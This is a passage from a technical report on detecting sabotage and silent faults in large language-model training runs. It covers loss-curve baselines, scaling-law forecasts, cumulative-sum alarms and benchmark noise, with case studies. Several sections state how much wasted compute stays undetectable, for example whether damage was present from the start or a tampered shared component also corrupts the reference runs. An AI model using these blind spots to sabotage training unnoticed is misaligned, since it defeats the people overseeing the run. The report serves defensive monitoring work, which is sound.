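The team compared the run with a 500-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, using about a thirteenth of the compute. The two normalised curves separated near the 60% mark, so the fault had been present for about 30% of the run, or some 127 billion tokens, before the raw curve turned upward. That late rise alone would have suggested a problem in the last part of the data, such as repeated text.

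The earlier date coincided with a restart of the job on a new allocation of computing resources, so the researchers didn't spend time on the late data. They ran the training with different batch sizes, measured how far each version departed from the reference, and found a numerical fault in the loss kernel, the low-level routine that computes the loss. The fault occurred only at certain sizes of microbatch, the part of a batch that the hardware processes at one time. After they repaired the routine and restarted from a point before the curves separated, the new curve followed the reference closely.

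This accident closely resembles the slow degradation a defender would need to detect. The change was in software, nothing crashed, and the loss kept falling for a long time. The reference curve moved the apparent start of the trouble earlier by almost a third of the run and gave the engineers a specific event to investigate.

But locating a fault after the raw loss has risen is easier than raising an alarm while the loss still looks healthy. Bergsma and colleagues recommend automatic alerts when a run departs too far from its reference, but they don't report when such an alert would have fired in this case, or how often it would have fired on healthy runs. The fault's timing also made detection easier. To normalise an unfinished run, the researchers chose the final loss that made its curve best match the reference between 25% and 50% of training, and the fault started at 60%, too late to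 distort that match.

### A larger test in 2026

*K2-Horizon* provides evidence that collapse also occurs at production scale. The K2 Team trained four models with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens each, about 24 times the largest Celerity dataset. Three of them use all their parameters for each token, while the largest model, a mixture of experts, uses fewer than 5 billion. When the team divided each model's loss curve by its median loss over the last 1% of steps, all four curves followed nearly the same path.

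Dividing by the final loss makes the curves meet at the end, but they didn't have to agree before that. The agreement is also better than the theory would suggest. All four models saw the same amount of data, so their tokens per parameter ranged from about 680 to 5,800, counting only the parameters active for each token. The K2 Team compensated by using a shorter timescale for the models with more tokens per parameter, but it is unclear whether this explains the match.

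The team compared finished runs, so the comparison doesn't show that the method would have caught a fault in progress. They present the match as a plot but don't report the size of the remaining gaps, which a defender would need to know to set an alarm. The comparison also leaves out the 375-billion-parameter flagship, the run most worth protecting, which had a different data plan.

The 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models received the same batches as each other at every step, and so did the other two models. A difficult batch should raise the loss of both models in a pair. Subtracting one normalised curve from the other should therefore remove part of the batch noise, which could make future comparisons more precise.

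### Damage that was there from the start

Dividing each loss by the run's final loss makes a reference curve precise, but it can also hide damage. A healthy run with a loss of 2.40 halfway through and 2.00 at the end has a normalised loss of 1.2 at the halfway point. If damage raises the loss by 2% throughout, the values become 2.448 and 2.04, and the normalised loss is still 1.2, so the curve keeps its shape even though the model is worse. Damage that instead adds a fixed 0.04 nats to the loss would change the normalised value only from 1.200 to 1.196.

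Qiu and colleagues note that an improvement leaves the collapse intact if it lowers the removable part of the loss by the same factor in models of every size. They suggest using this property to identify improvements that will carry over to larger models. By the same algebra, a harmful change that raises the removable part by the same factor at every size also leaves the collapse intact.

Damage that grows during the run is easier to see, but aligning the curve on its 25–50% stretch hides some of it. Suppose again that damage builds up steadily to 0.1 nats by the end. It averages 0.0375 nats over that stretch, and roughly this much gets counted as part of the model's normal level, leaving about 0.06 nats visible at the end. A rolling median would hide almost all of the damage because it follows the drift. With the alignment method, though, the team gets no independent comparison until the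 run is half finished.

A level forecast can partly fill this gap. Aligning a partial curve with the reference gives one estimate of the final loss, and the scaling law gives another from separate runs. In the example of damage from the start, the aligned curve would give 2.04 and the scaling law 2.00. That difference would be obvious if the forecast error were 0.2%, or 0.004 nats, but at 2%, or 0.04 nats, it could be forecast error alone. Bergsma and colleagues describe both methods, but they don't report using a disagreement between them as an alarm.

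### Planned changes and harmless deviations

Both baselines assume that the large run follows the same plan as the small ones. The K2 Team's switch to new data raised the flagship's loss from 0.88 to 1.10. After the switch, the learning rate also climbed again from near zero over 1,000 steps. The loss was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps on the new data, and curves from the first half could not show whether that was good.

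Mid-training had more of these breaks. The first of its four stages ended at a loss of 0.65, and the second, which used longer passages and a lower learning rate, began at 0.51. A fault introduced at one of these boundaries would coincide with a large, expected change in the loss, and the team would have no comparable earlier loss to check against.

A team could take small reference models through the same data changes, or measure the loss on a fixed set of held-out text. Bergsma and colleagues measured held-out loss on runs without planned data changes. They tested each Celerity model on the same 493 million tokens after every 5% of training, and the normalised curves matched except at the first few checkpoints. They suggest using held-out loss for runs whose data changes. Testing at 5% intervals gives only about twenty points per run, so it would show when a fault began much less precisely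 than training loss would.

Held-out text also helps to separate faults from harmless deviations. Among the Celerity models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, the larger ones departed from the common curve late in training without any bug. Their loss on the training data fell more than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. Restarts, changes in numerical precision and different microbatch sizes can also cause deviations, so Bergsma and colleagues advise teams to log these events next to the curve, along with the fraction of the data used so far.

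A team that changes its model or training design needs a new reference. Bergsma and colleagues trained their models with AdamW and used each piece of data only once. They warn that the patterns they found may change with other optimizers, repeated data or large changes to the data late in training. They found a loose match even between models with different vocabularies, passage lengths and data mixtures, but small damage is harder to detect when the match is loose.

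### When the reference runs are compromised too

Small and large runs usually share a code repository, a data pipeline and a group of engineers. If someone tampers with a shared component before the small runs start, the damage affects those runs too. The scaling law then predicts a loss that is already too high, the reference curve is distorted too, and the large run matches both.

The Celerity fault was visible because it affected only the larger run. It depended on the microbatch size, and the smaller model presumably never trained at one of the sizes that triggered it. The comparison works for faults that appear only at large scale, on particular machines or after a certain date, because they do not affect the reference run. It cannot detect a fault that raises the loss by the same proportion at every model size.

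A defender can reduce this risk by producing the reference runs from an older, reviewed copy of the code and data, and by storing the results where the people working on the main run can't change them. An older copy is less likely to contain the tampering, but it also lacks more of the legitimate changes made since, each of which can change the loss curve by itself.

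## How small a loss of progress could be detected, and how soon?

A sabotaged run that wastes a tenth of its compute may end with a loss only about 0.004 nats too high. If the team knew exactly what the loss should be, a standard statistical test would detect a difference that small within a few hundred steps. But the team has only a forecast, and even the best published forecasts can be off by about that much. Uncertainty in the forecast therefore limits detection far more than step-to-step noise in the loss.

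### From loss to lost compute

The two terms of the scaling law that shrink as the model and the dataset grow are together called the reducible loss, and E is the floor beneath them. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. When a team divides its compute between the two in the best way, a 1% increase in either lowers the loss equally, so the two terms shrink in step. The reducible loss then follows a power law in compute, which *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also uses:

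reducible loss ∝ C^−a, with a = αβ / (α + β)

C is compute, and α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens. (This a is about half the size of the shared exponent in the derivation of loss-curve collapse.) If damage wastes a share w of the compute, only 1 − w of it does useful work:

damaged reducible loss = healthy reducible loss × (1 − w)^−a

The constants can come from the Chinchilla law, which its developers fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the law. They got E = 1.817, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, so *a* is about 0.18.

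Suppose a run has 0.2 nats of reducible loss left at the end. This is an assumed figure, but the refitted law predicts it for a well-proportioned run of about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Wasting 10% of the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.9^−0.18, or 1.019, and so adds about 0.004 nats. We can also run the calculation backwards, to find how much waste a given increase in loss represents:

w = 1 − (1 + extra loss / reducible loss)^(−1/a)

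An extra 0.01 nats of loss corresponds to wasting about 24% of the run's compute. The exponent −1/a is about −5.6, so a small percentage change in the reducible loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute more than five times as large. If the forecast could be wrong by 0.01 nats, sabotage that wasted this much compute could go undetected.

Wasting the same share of compute raises the loss less in a larger run. At 10^25 operations, the refitted scaling law predicts only about 0.095 nats of reducible loss, and wasting a tenth of the compute adds less than 0.002 nats.

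The formula compares models that each have the best size for their compute budget, whereas a damaged run keeps its planned size and in effect learns from less data. The difference is negligible if the planned size was close to the best one. It matters for the many production models that train on far more data per parameter, because they gain little from extra data. Under the refitted law, wasting a tenth of the data raises the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.007 nats if it trains on 140 billion tokens, but by only 0.0013 nats if it trains on 14 trillion. The damage is harder to detect in the second case, even though the attacker has wasted a hundred times as much compute.

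### How far to trust those constants

Besiroglu and colleagues give standard errors of 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for E. The standard error of a is about 0.007 if the errors in the exponents are independent and about 0.01 if they are perfectly correlated. The error in E matters more, because a team calculates its reducible loss by subtracting E from the measured loss. An error of 0.03 nats is 15% of the assumed reducible loss of 0.2 nats.

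The choice of fit matters even more. The original Chinchilla fit had a lower floor than the refitted law, 1.693, and lower exponents, which make *a* about 0.155. For a run that ends at a loss of 2.02, the reducible loss is 0.20 nats under the refitted law and 0.33 under the original. The lower floor and lower exponent partly offset each other, so wasting 10% of the compute adds 0.0038 nats under the refitted law and 0.0054 under the original. An extra 0.01 nats corresponds to wasting 24% of the compute under the refitted law and 18% under the original.

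Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the original fitting program, which had stopped before it found the best values. The same error made the constants look far too certain. The original study gave an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with separately extracted data and found an interval about 0.045 wide.

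A defender also can't use another project's floor, because the floor depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens. The K2 Team's largest model averaged a loss of 0.88 halfway through pre-training, far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.817. A team has to fit the floor, E, to its own small runs before it can convert a gap in loss into lost compute.

### Adding up small deviations

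The spike score judges each step separately, like the control charts that Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. Such charts are good at catching large, sudden changes. Their weakness, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, is that each decision ignores all earlier readings. A thousand readings that are each slightly too high never trigger the alarm, though together they are strong evidence of a change.

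In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the deviations up, a method now called the cumulative-sum test. For a loss whose noise follows a bell curve, the score after each step is:

score = max(0, previous score + (shift / noise²) × (loss − baseline − shift/2))

The baseline is the loss a healthy run should have at that step. The shift is the increase the team wants to catch, and the noise is the standard deviation of the loss around the baseline. On a healthy run the loss equals the baseline on average, so subtracting shift/2 pulls the score down, and the zero limit stops it from going negative. Once the loss rises by the shift, the score climbs by an average of shift² / (2 × noise²) per step. The team raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

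A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, show that a threshold of ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ steps between false alarms. Dividing the threshold by the average climb gives the approximate detection delay:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / (shift² / (2 × noise²))

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a substantially shorter worst-case average delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for this version of the problem. Halme and Koivunen also checked the formula by simulation. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay grew in proportion to ln(γ) at the rate the formula predicts.

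If the shift is 0.004 nats, the noise is 0.015 nats and one false alarm is allowed per million steps, the score climbs by about 0.036 per step and has to reach 13.8, which takes about 390 steps. The noise figure is close to the 0.012 nats implied by one spike in the K2 Team's largest run. The table uses the same noise and false-alarm rate, and converts each shift into lost compute using a = 0.18 and 0.2 nats of reducible loss. All of these inputs are assumptions.

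| Shift in loss (nats) | Lost compute it represents | Approximate delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24% | 60 |
| 0.004 | 10% | 390 |
| 0.002 | 5% | 1,550 |
| 0.001 | 3% | 6,200 |
| 0.0004 | 1% | 39,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the delay, but even the smallest shift here would take less than a tenth of a 450,000-step run to find. Stricter control of false alarms adds less delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. Allowing one false alarm every million steps instead of every 10,000 would lengthen the delay from 260 steps to 390.

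Shifts of this size are hard to see on a plot. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. The change is invisible in the raw readings, but the cumulative-sum test raised an alarm 60 readings later. The alarm came early by luck, since the delay formula gives about 400 readings for their threshold. When they halved the threshold, the test raised a false alarm at reading 112.

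The last step at which the score was zero also gives an estimate of when the shift began. Engineers can compare that step with the log of restarts, code changes and data changes.

### What makes the delay longer

The 390-step figure assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at the step before. If a high loss tends to follow another high loss, neighbouring steps partly repeat the same evidence. Xie and colleagues describe a version of the test for this case, which compares each reading with the value predicted from earlier ones. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.8 (also an assumed figure) and fades steadily with distance, the delay is nine times as long, or about 3,500 steps. Poorly shuffled data could produce such correlation, so good shuffling makes monitoring more sensitive as well as training smoother.

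The figure also assumes that the whole shift arrives at once, while slow degradation would normally build up. For damage that grows at a steady rate, the best possible delay is roughly:

delay ≈ (6 × noise² × ln(γ) / slope²)^(1/3)

The slope is the extra loss added per step. The spike score could not detect a drift of 0.1 nats spread evenly over 450,000 steps. With the same assumed noise and false-alarm rate, a cumulative-sum test designed for steady drift would detect it after about 7,200 steps, when the drift had added only 0.0016 nats. A test designed for a sudden shift would take longer, because its score tends to fall until the added loss exceeds half the shift it is designed to detect. A team that doesn't know what size of shift to expect can run several versions of the test at once, each designed for a different size.

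Wasted compute is harder to spot than that drift if it begins partway through. If a tenth of every step's work is wasted from the halfway point of the same run, the training loss falls slightly more slowly, and its gap from the healthy curve grows from zero. Assuming the refitted exponents and 0.2 nats of reducible loss at the end, the best possible test would need about 35,000 steps, or 8% of the run, to detect the waste. By then the gap would be about 0.0007 nats, while the loss in a healthy run would have fallen by about 0.007 nats over the same steps. The test works only if the team can predict that normal fall with an error well below a tenth of its size.

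A team that applies the test to 1,000 curves, such as one for each expert or data source, gets up to 1,000 times as many false alarms unless it raises the thresholds. Keeping the total at one per million steps means allowing each curve only one per billion, which lengthens the detection delay from 390 steps to about 580. The increase is modest because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. The 580-step figure assumes that the damage shows up as clearly in one of those curves as it does in the overall loss. If damage affects several curves at once, a test that combines them can be faster than a test on any single one, and Halme and Koivunen review methods for combining them.

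### Why the baseline is the bottleneck

Averaging over more steps reduces noise but doesn't correct a wrong baseline. Bergsma and colleagues smoothed their loss curves over 100 steps, which would cut independent noise of 0.015 nats to 0.0015. Averaging 10,000 steps would cut it to 0.00015, but a baseline that was 0.005 nats too high would still be off by the same amount.

A baseline error of 0.01 nats in either direction would make the test useless. Suppose the test is designed to detect a shift of 0.004 nats. If the baseline is 0.01 nats too low, a healthy run triggers a false alarm after about 100 steps. If it is 0.01 nats too high, a run with 0.004 nats of damage still appears to be doing better than expected, so the score stays near zero.

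The second kind of error occurred in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), where a Chinchilla-style formula predicted too high a loss for the largest models tested, which had about a billion parameters.

Published forecasts vary widely in accuracy, and Marin's error of 0.2% on its largest Delphi model is among the smallest. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a scaling law to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 operations and used it to predict five larger runs. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. Forecasts are much less accurate when training repeats data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict models 2 to 20 times larger, some of which were trained on the same data up to 64 times. The typical error was 0.079 in the logarithm of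 the loss, or about 8%. Forecasts with errors that large may be good enough for deciding how much data to buy, but not for detecting sabotage.

The next table compares these errors by applying each to a loss of 2.25, the level of Marin's forecasts. It again assumes a = 0.18 and 0.2 nats of reducible loss. The last column gives the waste that would raise the loss by as much as the forecast error.

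| Forecast | Error | Equivalent in nats | Compute it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, largest Delphi model | 0.2% | 0.0045 | 12% |
| *Predict before you train*, average | 0.26% | 0.006 | 15% |
| *Predict before you train*, largest | 0.66% | 0.015 | 33% |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, typical | about 8% | 0.18 | Nearly all |

Even with the best of these forecasts, a loss of progress equivalent to about a tenth of the compute could go undetected. A forecast's accuracy is also known only after the run has finished, and a good fit to the small runs is weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted a scaling law by the standard method to each of four published sets of training runs, including Marin's Delphi runs and the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They then searched for other constants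 that matched the data at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Some of that range arose because the standard method stopped short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits were within 1% of the best possible match, and those fits still differed by a factor of about 75. These are extreme cases, and Marin's result shows that a forecast over a similar distance can be far more accurate. Even so, a defender shouldn't treat a single fitted curve as the known healthy level.

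A forecast's error bars may also be too narrow. In a simulation based on data resembling that of the Pythia family of language models, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that intervals meant to contain the true loss 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time at larger scales. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs, and that uncertainty about the loss floor adds to the forecast error. A team can therefore improve its baseline by making its largest reference run closer in size to the real run, though each such run costs more.

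### Luck between runs

A run's random seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of its data, also limits how accurate any forecast can be. The seed's effect on progress persists, so it acts like a wrong baseline in the cumulative-sum test, and averaging over more steps doesn't remove it.

Qiu and colleagues measured this variation on small networks by training each size with five seeds and dividing the standard deviation across seeds by the average reducible loss. If a is 0.18, each 1% of chance variation on this measure has the same effect on loss as gaining or losing about 5% of the compute.

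Few teams can train a large model several times to measure how much the results vary by chance. Marin did so for the largest Delphi sizes and published the checkpoints from multiple seeds, so other teams can measure this variation at up to 10^23 operations. Most scaling-law data lacks this information. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that every point in their four datasets comes from one run with one seed, and that the usual fitting method ignores the resulting randomness. The small runs used to build a baseline also vary by chance, and the fitted curve can partly reflect that variation instead of the real trend.

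### Using the run as its own baseline

A team can detect a sudden shift in loss without a scaling law. Near the end of a 450,000-step run with a constant learning rate and the assumed 0.2 nats of reducible loss, the loss of a healthy run falls by less than 0.001 nats in 10,000 steps, so the average over the previous 10,000 steps is a good enough baseline for catching a jump of 0.004 nats. Differences between random seeds and forecasting errors don't affect this comparison. A team that adds a cumulative-sum test to its existing alarms could expect to catch small, abrupt faults, such as one introduced by a restart.

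Like the rolling median, this baseline can't reveal damage that builds up gradually or was there from the start. To detect either, the team has to forecast the loss from smaller runs or from the early part of the run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that a model's final loss can generally be estimated from about a third of the way through training. Two-thirds of the compute is still left to protect at that point, but the forecast will include any damage that began earlier.

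Forecasts from even earlier in a run are much less precise. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 saw the first fifth of a very small model's loss curve, along with the run's settings and code, and predicted later losses with an average error of 0.045 nats. When it saw only the curve, its average error was 0.58 nats. This suggests that a good baseline depends heavily on knowing the plan for the run, including when the learning rate will fall. But even the smaller error is more than ten times the 0.004 nats at issue here.

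### What a late alarm costs

The loss from damage includes the compute wasted before the alarm, the time it takes to find the cause, and any work the team discards in a rollback. If the 450,000-step run takes 90 days, it completes 5,000 steps a day, so a delay of 390 steps lasts just under two hours. If the damage wastes a tenth of each step, the run loses a trivial 39 steps' worth of progress during that delay.

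The gradual case wastes more training. If a tenth of every step's work is lost from the halfway point, the best possible test takes about 35,000 steps, or seven days, to detect it, and the run loses the equivalent of 3,500 steps in that time. If the engineers then need another week to find the cause and keep training in the meantime, the run loses another 3,500, for a total of about 1.6% of its length. If nobody ever noticed, it would lose 22,500 steps, or 5%.

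A rollback to the halfway point would throw away the 70,000 steps taken since, or 16% of the run. That is ten times the compute the damage wasted before the repair, and three times what it would have wasted if the team had never found it. Pausing the run during the investigation would avoid further damage, but it would leave the processors idle for a week, the equivalent of 35,000 steps. When damage only slows learning, fixing the fault and continuing from the current state usually wastes the least compute. A rollback makes sense when the damage would last, for example because the model has learned from corrupted data, or when the team can no longer trust the model.

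Marin's training of a 32-billion-parameter model shows both responses. The loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team changed the model to fix it. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the loss rose briefly after the change, then returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps at the batch size of the K2 Team's largest model. Later, in the final stage of training, when the learning rate falls and the data improves, the team found that a stored mathematics dataset was contaminated and the shuffling method was distorting the loss. They cleaned the data, replaced the shuffling method and reran the whole stage.

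The spacing of saved checkpoints can matter more than the speed of detection, because teams may keep only some checkpoints permanently. In an earlier run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Marin kept a full permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps. If only those checkpoints remain when a team discovers a fault, returning to a clean state loses an average of 10,000 steps from before the damage began. At the assumed pace, that is two days of training, about 25 times the 390-step detection delay.

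## Do periodic evaluations show damage that the loss hides?

The training loss is an average over all the text in a batch, so it can look normal while a particular ability collapses. This happened briefly to the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*. At a checkpoint 20,000 steps into mid-training, its score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike. By the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores had passed their earlier levels. The team offers no explanation. Engineers would have missed the drop if they had watched only the loss, but they might have rolled the run back unnecessarily if they had relied on that single evaluation.

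### What teams test, and how often

The simplest check is to measure held-out loss separately for code, mathematics, each language and so on. If damage adds 0.1 nats to the loss on a kind of text that makes up 2% of the data, the overall loss rises by only 0.002 nats, which is less than the error of a good forecast. A separate measurement for that kind of text would show the full increase.

Benchmarks test whether the model can use what it has learned. During mid-training, the K2 Team ran eight of them, covering exam knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Benchmarks also let a team compare a new model with an older one at the same number of training tokens. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, their benchmark scores are still comparable, but their losses are not a good basis for comparison. The learning rates also have to be comparable.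 Hugging Face warns that a model still training at its peak rate looks worse than one whose rate has been falling, and advises lowering the rate on a copy of the model at peak rate before comparing the two.

Testing can start late. The K2 Team did not measure its main tracked benchmarks during the first phase of the flagship's pre-training, which took 210,000 of the 450,000 steps. A team could test saved checkpoints afterward to find out when a decline began, but this would not alert it at the time. The K2 Team also changed its test procedure between pre-training and mid-training, so scores from the two stages aren't comparable. The loss curve has a break at the same point.

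### Error from a limited number of questions

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

An accuracy of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 2.0 points, so evaluators could easily mistake a real decline of 2 points for chance variation.

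Two checkpoints usually answer the same questions, however, and a team can use this to reduce the error. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question that both models get right or both get wrong, and counts only the flips, where one model is right and the other wrong. If neither model is better, flips should go each way equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. The standard error of the difference is then roughly:

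standard error = √(share of questions that flip / N)

If 10% of 1,000 questions flip, this gives 1.0 points instead of 2.0.

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on compressed versions of finished models, using up to 25,282 questions. One change to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19. A drop that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests. The test also flagged a drop of 0.3 points on a 70-billion-parameter model, though less decisively. They also found that nearly half of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro had the same outcome in all ten runs of a model with slightly randomised answers. Leaving those questions out of such tests saves almost half the work and keeps most of the flips.

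Pairing helps less during training, because checkpoints thousands of steps apart differ more than a model and its compressed copy do. If two models were each 70% accurate but made unrelated mistakes, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of the questions, and pairing would not help.

### Noise between checkpoints

Adding questions to an evaluation can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, but not that anything is wrong with the run, because healthy models also get slightly better and worse during training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. In eight of nine task categories, scores rose and fell throughout training, and many individual answers were still switching between right and wrong late in the run. The larger models were not consistently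 steadier.

Over the last fifth of the largest model's training, its average score across the categories varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If doubling the compute would raise that average by 5 points, wasting a tenth of the compute would lower it by about 0.8 points. A team that accepts one false alarm per 1,000 evaluations needs eight or nine evaluations to detect that drop, according to the cumulative-sum formula. With one evaluation every 5,000 steps, that takes roughly 40,000 steps. The same waste would show up in the loss after about 390 steps. Both figures assume that the team knows what level to expect from a healthy run.

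Averaging checkpoints can make the curve of evaluation scores steadier. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) average the weights of several recent checkpoints and test the resulting model, while training continues from the unaveraged weights. If the random variation in N checkpoints is independent, averaging them divides its variance by N. They measured how consistently later checkpoints scored higher, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no relation. Averaging four checkpoints raised this figure from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading test, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU, an older exam benchmark. Nishida and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 0.6 to about 0.4 points.

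Production teams use this method. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model, tracks the average of 12 benchmarks for merged checkpoints across a run of 25 trillion tokens. At each point, the team tested merges over three spans and reported the best result. This works better for estimating how good the model could be than for detecting damage. A merge includes weights from before the damage began, which delays the signal, and picking the best of three tends to favour the least damaged merge.

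### Which benchmarks give a usable signal early

Many benchmarks are useless for monitoring early in training because the model can't do the tasks yet. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared 30 benchmarks by dividing the spread of scores among different models of similar size by the variation between one model's last few checkpoints. A high ratio means real differences between models are easier to distinguish from that variation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy varied within a 1.7-point range across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model.

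The ratio usually improved when the researchers replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A small model that solves almost no problems can still improve steadily on this measure. The table gives the ratios for models with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and the error when the researchers used models of up to that size to forecast the result of a 13-billion-parameter model. In the table, the usual score is accuracy or the share of problems solved.

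| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
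| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |

Bits per byte is clearly the better choice for early monitoring of mathematics and programming. But it is a kind of loss, measured on a small set of answers, so it might not show that a model has become worse at working out the correct answer if the model still assigns that answer a high probability.

Model developers already choose benchmarks this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, measured the noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. It replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could, and dropped some benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between favouring one answer and the other. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), about a small Hindi model, kept the benchmarks whose scores rose steadily during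 training, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. More questions don't guarantee a better signal. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole benchmark.

### The SmolLM3 restart

Evaluations revealed a fault caused by shared random seeds in Hugging Face's SmolLM3 run, which was planned to cover 11 trillion tokens. For two days, nothing in the logs looked wrong. At about 1 trillion tokens, the evaluations showed SmolLM3 performing worse than the older SmolLM2, even though it had better data and nearly twice as many parameters (3 billion versus 1.7 billion). SmolLM3's loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly.

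Without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints, the team would have had little reason to worry. The team's preparatory runs, which trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, had produced results that seemed reasonable. But those runs split the weight matrices between processors in the same way as the main run, so they probably contained the fault too. SmolLM2 fitted on a single processor and had never used the splitting code, so the team could use it as a reference without the fault.

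The engineers later compared small models with and without the split and found that the fault also raised the loss. But during the main run they had no healthy loss curve for comparison, and they couldn't directly use SmolLM2's because SmolLM3 had a new tokenizer.

The team fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap and restarted training from the beginning, discarding about 9% of the planned run. It judged that continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. A fault that wasted only a tenth of the compute would have done much less damage. SmolLM3 would probably have stayed ahead of SmolLM2, and the comparison would have looked reassuring.

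### Changed answers are not worse answers

When benchmark scores are noisy, a team can't establish damage by checking instead whether the model's individual answers have changed, because a tiny change to the weights can also change many answers. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (November 2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues copied a checkpoint of a small language model, altered the copy's weights by about one part in 100,000, and trained both versions on identical batches. After 200 steps, the two versions had almost the same loss on held-out text, but they disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. Fewer than 1% of the passages they generated were identical.

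Liu and colleagues attribute this to near-ties. When a model assigns two tokens nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change can reverse their order while hardly affecting the loss. In generated text, one different token changes the context for everything after it.

The altered model was not noticeably worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Each PIQA question has two options, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. A decline would be significant at the usual 5% level in McNemar's test only if at least 19 of the 28 changes were from right to wrong.

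The size of the effect depended heavily on the checkpoint and the model. In the small model, which had only 77 million parameters, making the same alteration at step 4,000 instead of step 2,000 changed none of the 200 PIQA answers. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small alterations changed about 2.3% of top predictions and at most 1.5% of the answers on each benchmark. "Almost the same" loss is also a loose standard here, because altering a checkpoint's state changed the held-out loss by up to 0.06 nats across the small-model tests. That is 15 times the 0.004 nats that might represent a tenth of a large run's compute. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a precise loss comparison would miss a harmful change.

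Finished models vary in the same way. When Kübler and colleagues ran one model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Two compressed versions of the model had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy. More flips from right to wrong than from wrong to right are evidence of damage. Flips alone are a reason to look for a cause, which may be ordinary rounding.

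### Damage that no benchmark covers

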